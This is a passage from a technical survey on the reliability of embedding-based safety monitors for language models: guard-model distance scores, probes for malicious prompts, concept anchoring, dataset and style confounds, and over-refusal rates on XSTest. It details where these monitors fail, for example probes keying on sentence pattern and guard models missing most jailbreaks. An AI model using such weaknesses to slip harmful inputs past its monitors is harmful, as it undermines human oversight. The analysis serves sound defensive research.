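Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but this average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. The average over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

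In the last three rows, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the detections. The distance still added 4 to 11 percentage points in those rows, compared with 18 for jailbreaks. It detected almost none of the insecure code.

In a plot of the vectors, most familiar conversations lay along a line from safe to unsafe. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery, also fell along this line, which may explain why the distance helped least with them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors lose distinctions that did not matter in training, a problem called feature collapse.

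### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

Feng and colleagues measured how often unfamiliar but harmless inputs cause false alarms by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the monitor's training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that still flagged only 1% of the familiar safe conversations.

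Hua and colleagues, in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found the same problem in detectors for models that take images and text. Simple distance scores fitted only to harmless examples did well when the harmless test examples came from the training dataset. But the precision of JailDAM, an earlier one-class detector, fell sharply when it was given harmless examples of an unfamiliar kind. Hua and colleagues designed their contrastive score to avoid this.

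Adding examples of the new kind of input to the safe data can also reduce false alarms. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%. But until someone notices the false alarms, confirms that the conversations are harmless and adds them to the data, the monitor would flag nearly every Swahili conversation.

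## Can a concept be given its place before training?

In small networks, researchers have used a handful of labels to give the colour red a chosen place during training. They have not yet tried the method on a safety concept such as deception.

A detector built only from safe examples can fail because nobody knows in which direction of the embedding space the unsafe ones lie. To avoid this problem, an engineer can choose a direction for a concept before training, label some examples of the concept, and add a loss term that pulls them in that direction. An auditor then knows where to look in the trained network, provided that the unlabelled examples of the concept end up there too.

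### Prototypes and axes with a meaning

CAC also fixes positions before training, but its anchors are equally far apart, so the distances between them don't show which classes are similar. *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (2019) describes a way to place similar classes closer together on a sphere, using word embeddings of the class names to measure similarity. Copying these similarities directly would leave some classes too close together, so the loss only preserves their order. Suppose the word embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and truck, and 0.2 for dog and truck. Prototypes with cosines of −0.3, −0.5 and −0.6 keep that order with every pair more than 100° apart.

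A concept's name can be a poor guide to what its examples are like. *Fine-Grain Few-Shot Vision via Domain Knowledge as Hyperspherical Priors* (2020) gives the example of the Florida jay and the cardinal, whose names hardly differ in meaning even though one bird is blue and the other red. A safety audit could have the same problem if "harmful" and "harmless" have similar word embeddings because they occur in similar sentences.

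*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) assigns meanings to the axes instead. Whitening transforms the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The engineer collects representative examples of each concept, and training aligns one axis with each set, so that examples of the concept have larger values on that axis than other inputs do. An auditor can then check for a concept by reading a single coordinate. With either method, the embedding may still reflect an input's vocabulary instead of its intent.

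### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fix the places of a few concepts and leave the rest of the space free. In their later summary, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, they prefer this to searching a trained network because a researcher who finds features related to the Golden Gate Bridge can't be sure of having found them all. Suppressing the known ones may therefore leave others intact. They also argue that only a small fraction of a large model's concepts bear on safety, so it may be enough to anchor those few.

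The encoder normalises each embedding to length 1, giving $\hat z = z/\|z\|$. The total loss is the network's task loss plus a weighted sum of some of the terms below. The anchor $v$ is a fixed vector of length 1, and $D$ is a set of coordinates reserved for a concept.

| Term | Formula | Examples it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of $(\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j)^{100}$ over pairs | All | Pushes near-duplicates apart |
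| Anchor | $1-\hat z\cdot v$ | Labelled | Pulls towards $v$ |
| Subspace | $\sum_{i\notin D}\hat z_i^2$ | Labelled | Pulls into the reserved coordinates |
| Anti-anchor | $\max(0,\hat z\cdot v)$ | All | Pushes away from $v$ |
| Anti-subspace | $\sum_{i\in D}\hat z_i^2$ | All | Pushes out of the reserved coordinates |

The exponent of 100 makes the separation term very selective. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003. The subspace term suits concepts that need more than one direction. Fraser and Wielopolski use it to pull bright, saturated colours into a plane, where the hues can form a colour wheel.

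### Red in an autoencoder

They tested the method on an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an input to an embedding and whose decoder rebuilds the input from it. The inputs were colours, each given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The embeddings had four or five dimensions, and the anchor for red was the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0) in the four-dimensional version.

The labels were deliberately incomplete and noisy. A colour with components $r$, $g$ and $b$ received the label "red" with probability

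$$0.08\,\Big[r\Big(1-\frac{g}{2}-\frac{b}{2}\Big)\Big]^8$$

This gives 8% for pure red, 0.8% for orange (1, 0.5, 0) and 0.03% for yellow (1, 1, 0). On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples in a run had the label, or about 0.09%.

That percentage makes the labels look scarcer than they were, because the samples came from a grid of only 512 colours. With uniform sampling, pure red would appear about 188 times and have the label about 15 times. The other 173 samples would be unlabelled but identical to the labelled ones, so the encoder had to give them the same embedding. The experiment tests whether neighbouring shades end up near the labelled colour, but not whether very different-looking examples of a concept would end up near each other.

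### Suppressing and deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression leaves the weights alone and subtracts the part of the embedding that points along the anchor:

$$\hat z' = \hat z - (\hat z\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Ablation permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the anchored coordinate.

They measured the damage by the mean squared error across the rebuilt colour's three components. The error would be 1/4 if the decoder turned red into middle grey, and 1/3 on average if it produced a random colour. The table shows how much the error rose from almost zero. The first network used only attraction, while the second also used repulsion to keep other colours off the red axis.

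| Colour | Attraction only: suppression | Attraction only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first network, ablation destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, so the network had placed it on the negative half of the red axis, and ablation removes that coordinate whatever its sign. The appendix gives a version of suppression that acts only on embeddings with a positive cosine to the anchor, which would explain why suppression spared cyan.

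To free the axis for red, Fraser and Wielopolski pushed all colours off it early in the second network's training and only then pulled the labelled ones towards the anchor. The timing mattered because they could not find fixed weights for the loss terms that worked well in any of their experiments.

They describe the errors for red as approaching theoretical bounds, but 1/4 and 1/3 are only the expected errors for grey and random output, respectively. A decoder that turned red into cyan would have an error of 1.

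Suppressing red should also partly damage related colours. Suppression moves an embedding by its cosine with the anchor. If the decoder is roughly linear and the cosine matches the colour's similarity to red, the squared error should grow with the square of the similarity. Fraser and Wielopolski computed similarity from hue, saturation and brightness, and its square explained 99% of the variation in error ($R^2 = 0.99$). The fit implies errors of about 0.13 for orange, which has a similarity of 0.67, and 0.03 for yellow, which has a similarity of 0.33.

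All these figures come from favourable runs. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks of each kind with different random starting weights, then chose, from those with the best trade-offs, one whose damage most closely followed similarity to red.

| Intervention | $R^2$, chosen network | $R^2$, all 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, attraction only | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Ablation, with repulsion | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 |

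For ablation, they compared the error with the cube of the similarity, a relationship they observed but did not derive. They attribute the greater variation to normalisation, which follows ablation and stretches whatever is left. If red's embedding before normalisation is (4, 0.3, 0, 0), ablation leaves (0, 0.3, 0, 0). Normalisation turns this into (0, 1, 0, 0), so a small and perhaps accidental component determines the output entirely.

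Fraser reports in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a page on the grant platform Manifund, that choosing in advance where the deleted concept should go solved this problem in further runs.

Another experiment removed the whole plane that held the hues. This raised the error by 0.14 to 0.26 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and left black, grey and white intact. The method therefore also worked for a concept that no single direction could represent.

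### Colours in a transformer

Fraser has since applied the method to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". Each label applies to a whole equation and doesn't indicate which token is red, so Fraser uses a smooth minimum over the tokens to concentrate the pull on whichever token is already closest to the anchor.

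According to Fraser's updates on Manifund, six experiments with methods and hypotheses fixed in advance showed that red can be anchored in this setting. Without repulsion, the anchor pulled the entire colour space towards it. With repulsion, the less red a colour was, the less it aligned with the anchor, and colours without red were nearly at right angles to it. The networks mixed colours about as accurately as before. Fraser had not yet tested whether suppressing the anchored direction would stop a network from completing equations that involve red.

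All results so far concern colours, not deception, harmful intent or any other safety concept. The plan in z0u's *SCA2*, the project's code repository, leaves language models and real safety targets to later stages, with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the leading candidate.

Work on a different method suggests that, in language models, knowing where a concept lies may not be enough to control it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained on chunks of text labelled with the concepts they contain. Activating a concept strongly did not by itself make the model write about it, because the concept's direction could also favour unrelated tokens such as filler words. Extra training that injected the direction at the relevant tokens improved control without reducing general ability.

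### Do unlabelled examples follow?

The method depends on an assumption that Fraser and Wielopolski write as

$$|\hat z\cdot v| \approx \text{similarity of the input to the concept}$$

They stress that this is an empirical result of training, not a mathematical identity. The anchor term acts only on labelled examples, and unlabelled ones move with them only because the encoder uses the same weights for every input. That works well for colours, since two shades of red differ only slightly in three numbers. A forged invoice and a false compliment are both deceptive, but as inputs they may have too little in common for an encoder to represent them similarly.

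Repulsion can make this worse, because it acts on every example. Let $q$ be the share of a colour's appearances that have the label, and $c$ its cosine with the anchor. With weight $\lambda_a$ on the anchor term and $\lambda_r$ on the anti-subspace term, the average of these two losses is

$$q\lambda_a(1-c)+\lambda_r c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = q\lambda_a/(2\lambda_r)$, up to a maximum of 1. For pure red, $q$ is 0.08, so the anchor term needs 25 times the weight of the repulsion to bring red all the way to the anchor. For a form of the concept that never has a label, $q$ is 0 and the best cosine is 0 for any positive amount of repulsion. The task loss and the shared weights may still carry such a form towards the anchor, but these two terms only push it away. Reducing the repulsion late in training, as Fraser and Wielopolski do, weakens the push without adding a pull.

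One worry is that training on a network's internal representations teaches the network to hide them. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* responds that no loss term discourages the network from representing a concept, and that the anchor only nudges the concept towards a particular direction. But repulsion discourages unlabelled forms of the concept from using the reserved direction, where the auditor will look.

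One of Fraser's experiments without an anchor shows that a network can represent two forms of the same concept separately. He trained a transformer on colour names and hex codes (such as "#f00" for red), but never put both in the same equation. It learned both tasks well, using different internal representations. A variant that also trained on mixed equations could combine names with codes, but the representations stayed separate. It is still unclear whether labelling "red" would also bring "#f00" to the anchor.

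An auditor can test for this by leaving one form of the concept, such as lies about money, out of the labelling and measuring how closely it aligns with the anchor after training. The auditor can also remove the anchored direction and train a linear classifier on what remains. If the classifier still recognises new examples of deception, then deception, or something that accompanies it in the data, is also represented elsewhere. If the classifier fails, that is weaker evidence that no other representation exists, because the remaining information may not be linear.

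The held-out form should also come from a different source. For language models, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling passages automatically or from information about their source. The anchor might then attract the style of a source instead of deception.

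## When does a cluster reflect the data's source, topic or style?

Harmful examples can form a cluster because they share a source, a topic or a style that the harmless examples lack. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes harmful recordings that formed a tight cluster, apparently because a speech synthesiser had produced all of them. An auditor can expose such a confound by testing harmful examples without the suspected feature and harmless examples with it.

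### Synthetic speech

Roh and colleagues studied whether further training on harmless recordings makes an audio language model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They chose the recordings by measuring how close each was to the nearest harmful recording.

In one comparison, the harmless recordings came from SD-QA, a collection of 6,083 factual questions spoken by native speakers from 11 English accent regions. For the harmful recordings, Google's text-to-speech software read aloud 520 written requests from AdvBench. Harm and synthetic speech therefore always occurred together.

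They compared the two sets in three embedding spaces. For the two audio encoders, they averaged the vectors over time, normalised the result and measured cosine distances. They also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, reduces them to two dimensions.

| Encoder | What its embeddings mainly reflect | Harmful and harmless recordings on the map |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | Voice, intonation and recording conditions | Clearest separation, with a tight harmful cluster |
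| Sentence encoder | The words of a transcript | Moderate separation |
| Whisper | Both the words and the sound | Heavy overlap |

Roh and colleagues attribute the WavLM cluster to traces of synthetic speech. The ranking of the three encoders is based on how the maps look, not on a measure such as the silhouette score, but some of the distances are consistent with it. GC Accents, another harmless collection, consists of questions read by a different synthesiser. In Whisper's space, some of these recordings were at a distance of 0.000 from a harmful recording. One was a question about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chilli paste, whose nearest harmful neighbour was a request about insider trading. The closest natural recordings they list from SD-QA were at 0.015.

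The WavLM map alone doesn't show that the encoder detects harm, though an auditor who saw only that map might conclude that it does. The map compares only the first and last rows of the next table, where both explanations predict the same result.

| Recording | In the cluster if it reflects synthetic speech? | In the cluster if it reflects harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, synthetic | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, natural | No | Yes |
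| Harmless, synthetic | Yes | No |
| Harmless, natural | No | No |

An auditor can check whether the recording source explains the clusters by giving both classes the same source, for example by having Google's software read the SD-QA questions too. If the harmful recordings still cluster, the difference between synthetic and natural speech can't be the reason. The texts could still explain the clustering, because SD-QA contains questions and AdvBench contains mostly commands, so an encoder could separate them by intonation or sentence form.

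### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Sentence form is also a problem for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal vectors. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions. The table gives the range of accuracies across the seven models.

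| Harmful training data | New prompts from the training collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

A probe that labeled every prompt harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions came close to these scores. They may have learned that instructions are harmless, because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mainly instructions. Accuracy doesn't show whether these probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. If they did, a different threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

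Probing a different layer did not solve the problem. In three of the models, probes on the first, middle and last layers correctly classified between 23% and 46% of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also trained a nuisance baseline, a naive Bayes classifier that counts only words and short word sequences. On new prompts from the training collections, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A probe's high accuracy on these collections is therefore no evidence that it uses more than wording. The probe may still use more than wording, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

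When a detector clearly beats a nuisance baseline, the features in that baseline can't fully explain its score. But another irrelevant feature might explain it, so Kadadekar's audit of safe centroids used separate controls for length, style and the prompt alone.

The most direct test used matched pairs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts to remove the original sentence pattern. Both versions are harmless, so a good probe should classify them as harmless. The table gives the accuracy on AdvBench for probes trained with Alpaca.

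| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged 74% to 79% of the cleaned prompts, although the harmful content was gone. Most of these false alarms disappeared after rephrasing, so the sentence pattern seems to have caused them. However, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that resembled the original words, giving "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some cleaned prompts may be strange text that still resembles the harmful version. The rephrased prompts are also all harmless, so they don't show whether the probes would catch a harmful prompt with the new sentence pattern.

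If a detector passes a test with matched pairs, nothing that the two members of a pair share can explain its success. Depending on how closely the pairs match, this can rule out topic, length, template and source as explanations. It doesn't rule out differences introduced by the editing that creates the pairs. For example, if a language model writes all the harmless versions and people write the harmful ones, a detector can succeed by recognising the model's style.

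Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models classified between 96.5% and 100% of each collection correctly. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the test used the original prompts, in which harmful content and sentence pattern were still correlated. Repeating it on the cleaned prompts would show whether the models do better than the probes.

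### Transfer between datasets

Probes transfer better when they are trained on more datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Fomin trained each probe on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out.

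With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. For the four models in the main comparison, the AUROC on new datasets ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. These results are much better than chance, but AUROC is not affected by the threshold problems that may have lowered the accuracies in *False Sense of Security*.

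Detection rates varied widely across datasets and probes, which the overall figures don't show. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. On average, a detector that used Mahalanobis distance was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the Llama probe.

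A probe can use a prompt's dataset as a shortcut to its label, because 11 of the 17 test datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same layer of the Llama model. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a small number of active features.

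A probe may not depend on a shortcut even when one is available. Removing 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. In another experiment, removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset reduced accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 for random directions. Some of the directions that identify the dataset apparently also help to identify attacks, so an engineer can't delete them all without losing some accuracy.

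David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved transfer by following each prompt with an instruction to classify it. The probe then reads the model's vector at the end of the instruction. They used 13 datasets and three models, and tested each probe on datasets it had not seen. With Llama, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936. An instruction offering the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as one offering "malicious" and "benign" (0.934), so the improvement did not depend on safety vocabulary in the instruction.

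The geometry was also tested without a trained probe. The test used the average vector of malicious prompts from all attack sources except one, minus the average vector of harmless prompts, and measured how well this direction separated the remaining source from harmless prompts. Without an added classification instruction, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama, 0.96 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma. In Gemma, the directions for different attack sources were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. Adding the instruction raised Gemma's average cosine to 0.90 and its AUROC to about 0.93.

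A direction that works for a new attack source must reflect something that attacks from different sources have in common, which is good evidence that these vectors contain more than the quirks of individual datasets. But the harmless prompts came from the same pool in every test, so the common feature could be a style that most attacks share and ordinary chat lacks. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. The probe also misses many attacks at a strict threshold. When it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of malicious ones without the instruction and 51% with the version of it that names the real classes.

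If a detector stays accurate on a new dataset, its accuracy there can't come from artefacts that occur only in the training datasets. Qiu and Li's prototype detector was much less accurate on most new collections, so its results don't rule out such artefacts. Even a detector that transfers well may still rely on artefacts that the old and new datasets share. Fomin notes that testing on datasets built by similar methods makes a detector look more reliable than it will be in deployment.

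An auditor can also leave out a whole category of harm, for example by training a detector on violence and malware and testing it on fraud. If the detector still works, it isn't only recognising the topics in its training data, but it could be relying on a shared source or template, because the fraud prompts may come from the same dataset as the others. Fomin points out this limitation in TaskTracker, an earlier detector whose developers held out types of attack but used the same datasets for training and testing. The auditor can avoid this problem by taking both the fraud prompts and harmless prompts about money from a new source.

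### Alarming words and neutral wording

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a request it could have answered safely and helpfully. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The safe half of XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process, measures such errors. The table compares error rates on these prompts. The figures are not a ranking because probes and guard models flag a prompt, while chat models refuse to answer it.

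| System | Safe XSTest prompts flagged or refused |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' probes | 40–80% |
| Chat model without a defence | 12.2% |
| The same model with ReFuse, a jailbreak detector | 15.6% |
| The same model with RPO, an earlier defence | 28.3% |
| Arbiter, a guard model | 4.8% |

The middle three rows come from *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, refining many words at once. With RPO, the model refused on average fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming, but 28.3% of the XSTest prompts. An audit that used only ordinary questions as its harmless examples would have missed the excessive refusals on XSTest.

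*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), written by Arbiter's own developers, is the source of the Arbiter figure and also reports an F1 of 95.57%. If they used all 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the two figures correspond to 12 false alarms and 6 missed unsafe prompts. Arbiter does not classify by distance to a cluster, but its result shows that the text of these prompts contains enough information to tell most of the safe ones from the unsafe ones, so the probes' high error rates are not an unavoidable result of ambiguous prompts.

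Both error rates are necessary, because a detector that flags everything catches every unsafe prompt. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports two refusal rates for its held-out pairs, one for the 1,539 prompts that a model should refuse and one for the 1,539 that it should answer.

A detector that does well on both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest can't be responding only to alarming words. But XSTest doesn't test harmful requests that lack such words, because its unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones and keep most of their vocabulary. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that whether five Qwen3.5 models refused a harmful prompt depended partly on its wording. Framing can have a much larger effect. In Fomin's comparison, the guard model Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. People can also deliberately build harmful inputs that land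 in a harmless region of an embedding space.

### Backgrounds in images

Image detectors have a similar weakness, because a familiar background can make an unfamiliar object look familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the type of bird. For unfamiliar inputs, they used either land and water scenes without a known bird or images from datasets with other backgrounds. The table gives FPR95 for a score based on the classifier's outputs.

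| Training images with the matching background | Land and water scenes | iSUN | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

A stronger correlation between bird and background made all four kinds of unfamiliar image harder to detect. But the correlation doesn't explain all the errors, because the detector still accepted 59.9% of the scenes at 50% correlation, where the background gives no information about the bird. Results for the scenes varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so the difference between 50% and 70% is only suggestive.

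Mahalanobis distance worked much better than softmax confidence on the easier images. At 70%, it accepted 0.8% of images from the three other collections, while softmax confidence accepted 47.5%. For the land and water scenes, it accepted 69.4%, compared with 74.7% for softmax confidence. An auditor who tested only house numbers and unrelated scenes would conclude that the distance score works almost perfectly.

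Ming, Yin and Li use a simple model to show why a classifier can be confident about such a scene. Suppose it has learned to combine the features of the bird with those of the background, and that both types of bird are equally common. If an image has no relevant bird features, then

$$P(\text{waterbird}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta u}}$$

where $u$ is the strength of the water signal and $\beta$ is a positive constant. With $\beta = 1$ and $u = 1.5$, the probability is 95%, although the image contains no bird. A stronger signal can bring the probability as close to 1 as one likes.

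Class averages can also reflect the background that usually appears with a class. In an invented two-dimensional space, suppose the first coordinate is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 for no bird, and the second is 2 for a water background and −2 for a land background. If 90% of the birds in each class have the matching background, the waterbird centroid is at (1, 1.6) and the landbird centroid is at (−1, −1.6).

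| Image | Position | Distance to nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 |
| Empty lake | (0, 2) | 1.08 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 |

The empty lake looks more familiar than a waterbird on land. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images must accept the waterbird on land, so it also accepts the empty lake.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving each class several prototypes. Its method, SPROD, first labels each training image by the nearest class average. It then splits the images in each class into one group for the correct label and one for each wrong label. It averages each group, reassigns each image to the nearest average within its class, and recomputes the averages, which become the prototypes. An image's score is its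 distance to the nearest prototype.

In the example, a waterbird on land is closest to the landbird centroid, so SPROD gives such images their own group. The waterbird prototypes are then (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both kinds of waterbird are at distance 0 from a prototype and the empty lake is at distance 1, so a detector can reject the lake without rejecting any birds. On five datasets with misleading features, Zohrabi and colleagues report average improvements of 4.7% in AUROC and 9.3% in FPR95 over the second-best method.

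More recent image models can also rely on context. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a language model that accepts images, on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model wrongly reported that the object was present in 56% to 65% of cases. An OOD detector that uses such a model's embeddings could have the same weakness, though this test did not involve OOD detection.

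To check whether an embedding depends on the background, auditors can test it on familiar backgrounds without the familiar objects, and on familiar objects against unusual backgrounds. Passing rules out dependence on the backgrounds tested, but not on features that nobody thought to vary, such as the camera or the time of day. SPROD does not need labels for the misleading feature, but it needs training images that break the pattern. If every waterbird in the training data stood on water, no image would show that the water was irrelevant, and SPROD would have no second group to find.

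## When do distances, maps and example-based explanations mislead?

Distances between embeddings can mislead even when source, topic and style are controlled for. Cosine similarity also depends on how training happened to scale the coordinates, on a component that all embeddings share and, for text, on length. Two-dimensional maps distort the distances further. People who look at the examples in a cluster may also settle on a description that doesn't match what the network responds to.

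### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

Some training objectives determine a model's predictions but not the cosines between its embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for matrix factorisation, a linear method used in recommender systems. The data are a matrix $X$ with one row per user and one column per item, which records what each user bought or watched. The model learns matrices $A$ and $B$ such that $XAB^\top$ approximates $X$. The rows of $B$ are the item embeddings and the rows of $XA$ are the user embeddings. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings. One common objective is

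$$\min_{A,B}\;\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$$

Both terms depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. Let $D$ be any diagonal matrix with positive entries. Replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$ stretches or shrinks each coordinate of the items and does the opposite to the users, so the product stays the same:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = ADD^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$$

The loss and all the predictions stay the same, but the angles between items change. The table shows an invented example with one user and two items.

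| Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

An auditor could conclude that the same items are unrelated, similar or nearly opposite, depending on how the embeddings are scaled. Steck and colleagues show that when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0.

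Another common objective penalises the lengths of the user and item embeddings separately, much as weight decay does. It determines the embeddings up to a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. The cosines are therefore unique, but they aren't necessarily meaningful. Among all rescalings of the example, the sum of the squared lengths is lowest when the items have a cosine of 0.33. If the user in the first row were at (1, 1) instead, the sum would be lowest at a cosine of 0.

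### How far this applies to deep encoders

Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but they tested only linear models. Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if embeddings are normalised during training, because stretching a coordinate would then change their lengths. He names CLIP and sentence-transformers, a family of sentence encoders, as models trained this way. *Semantics at an Angle* (2025) likewise notes that contrastive methods for images often normalise embeddings before computing the loss. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the directions.

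Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because a stretch in one coordinate can offset a shrink in another and leave lengths unchanged. For example, the two items in the first row of the table are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) after normalisation. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. Normalisation therefore removes the freedom to rescale if the embeddings are varied enough, which is likely with a large training set.

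Ordinary classifiers and language models usually compute a softmax over dot products without normalising. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove how much freedom this leaves. Suppose two models give every input the same class probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any classes $a$ and $b$ is then also the same, and taking logarithms gives

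$$(w'_a-w'_b)\cdot z' = (w_a-w_b)\cdot z$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the two models' embeddings of one input and the $w$ are their class weights. With enough independent pairs of classes, these equations imply that $z' = Qz$ for a single invertible matrix $Q$. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) contains a recent version of the proof. Any linear classifier that works on one model's embeddings has an exact counterpart for the other's, but the cosines can differ.

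For a fixed set of classes, the theorem requires at least one more class than there are dimensions. A filter with 384-dimensional embeddings would need at least 385 classes, but one that only labels text "harmful" or "harmless" has two. Two such filters could give identical outputs even if no linear transformation maps one filter's embeddings onto the other's.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much such a matrix can change cosines and nearest neighbours. He inserted one into a small trained image network and cancelled its effect in the next layer, so the predictions stayed the same. Cosines changed by 0.05 on average, and about eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same (an average Jaccard similarity of 0.72). With a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of images got a different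 nearest neighbour. Cain chose these matrices himself, so the results show what is possible rather than how much separately trained networks differ.

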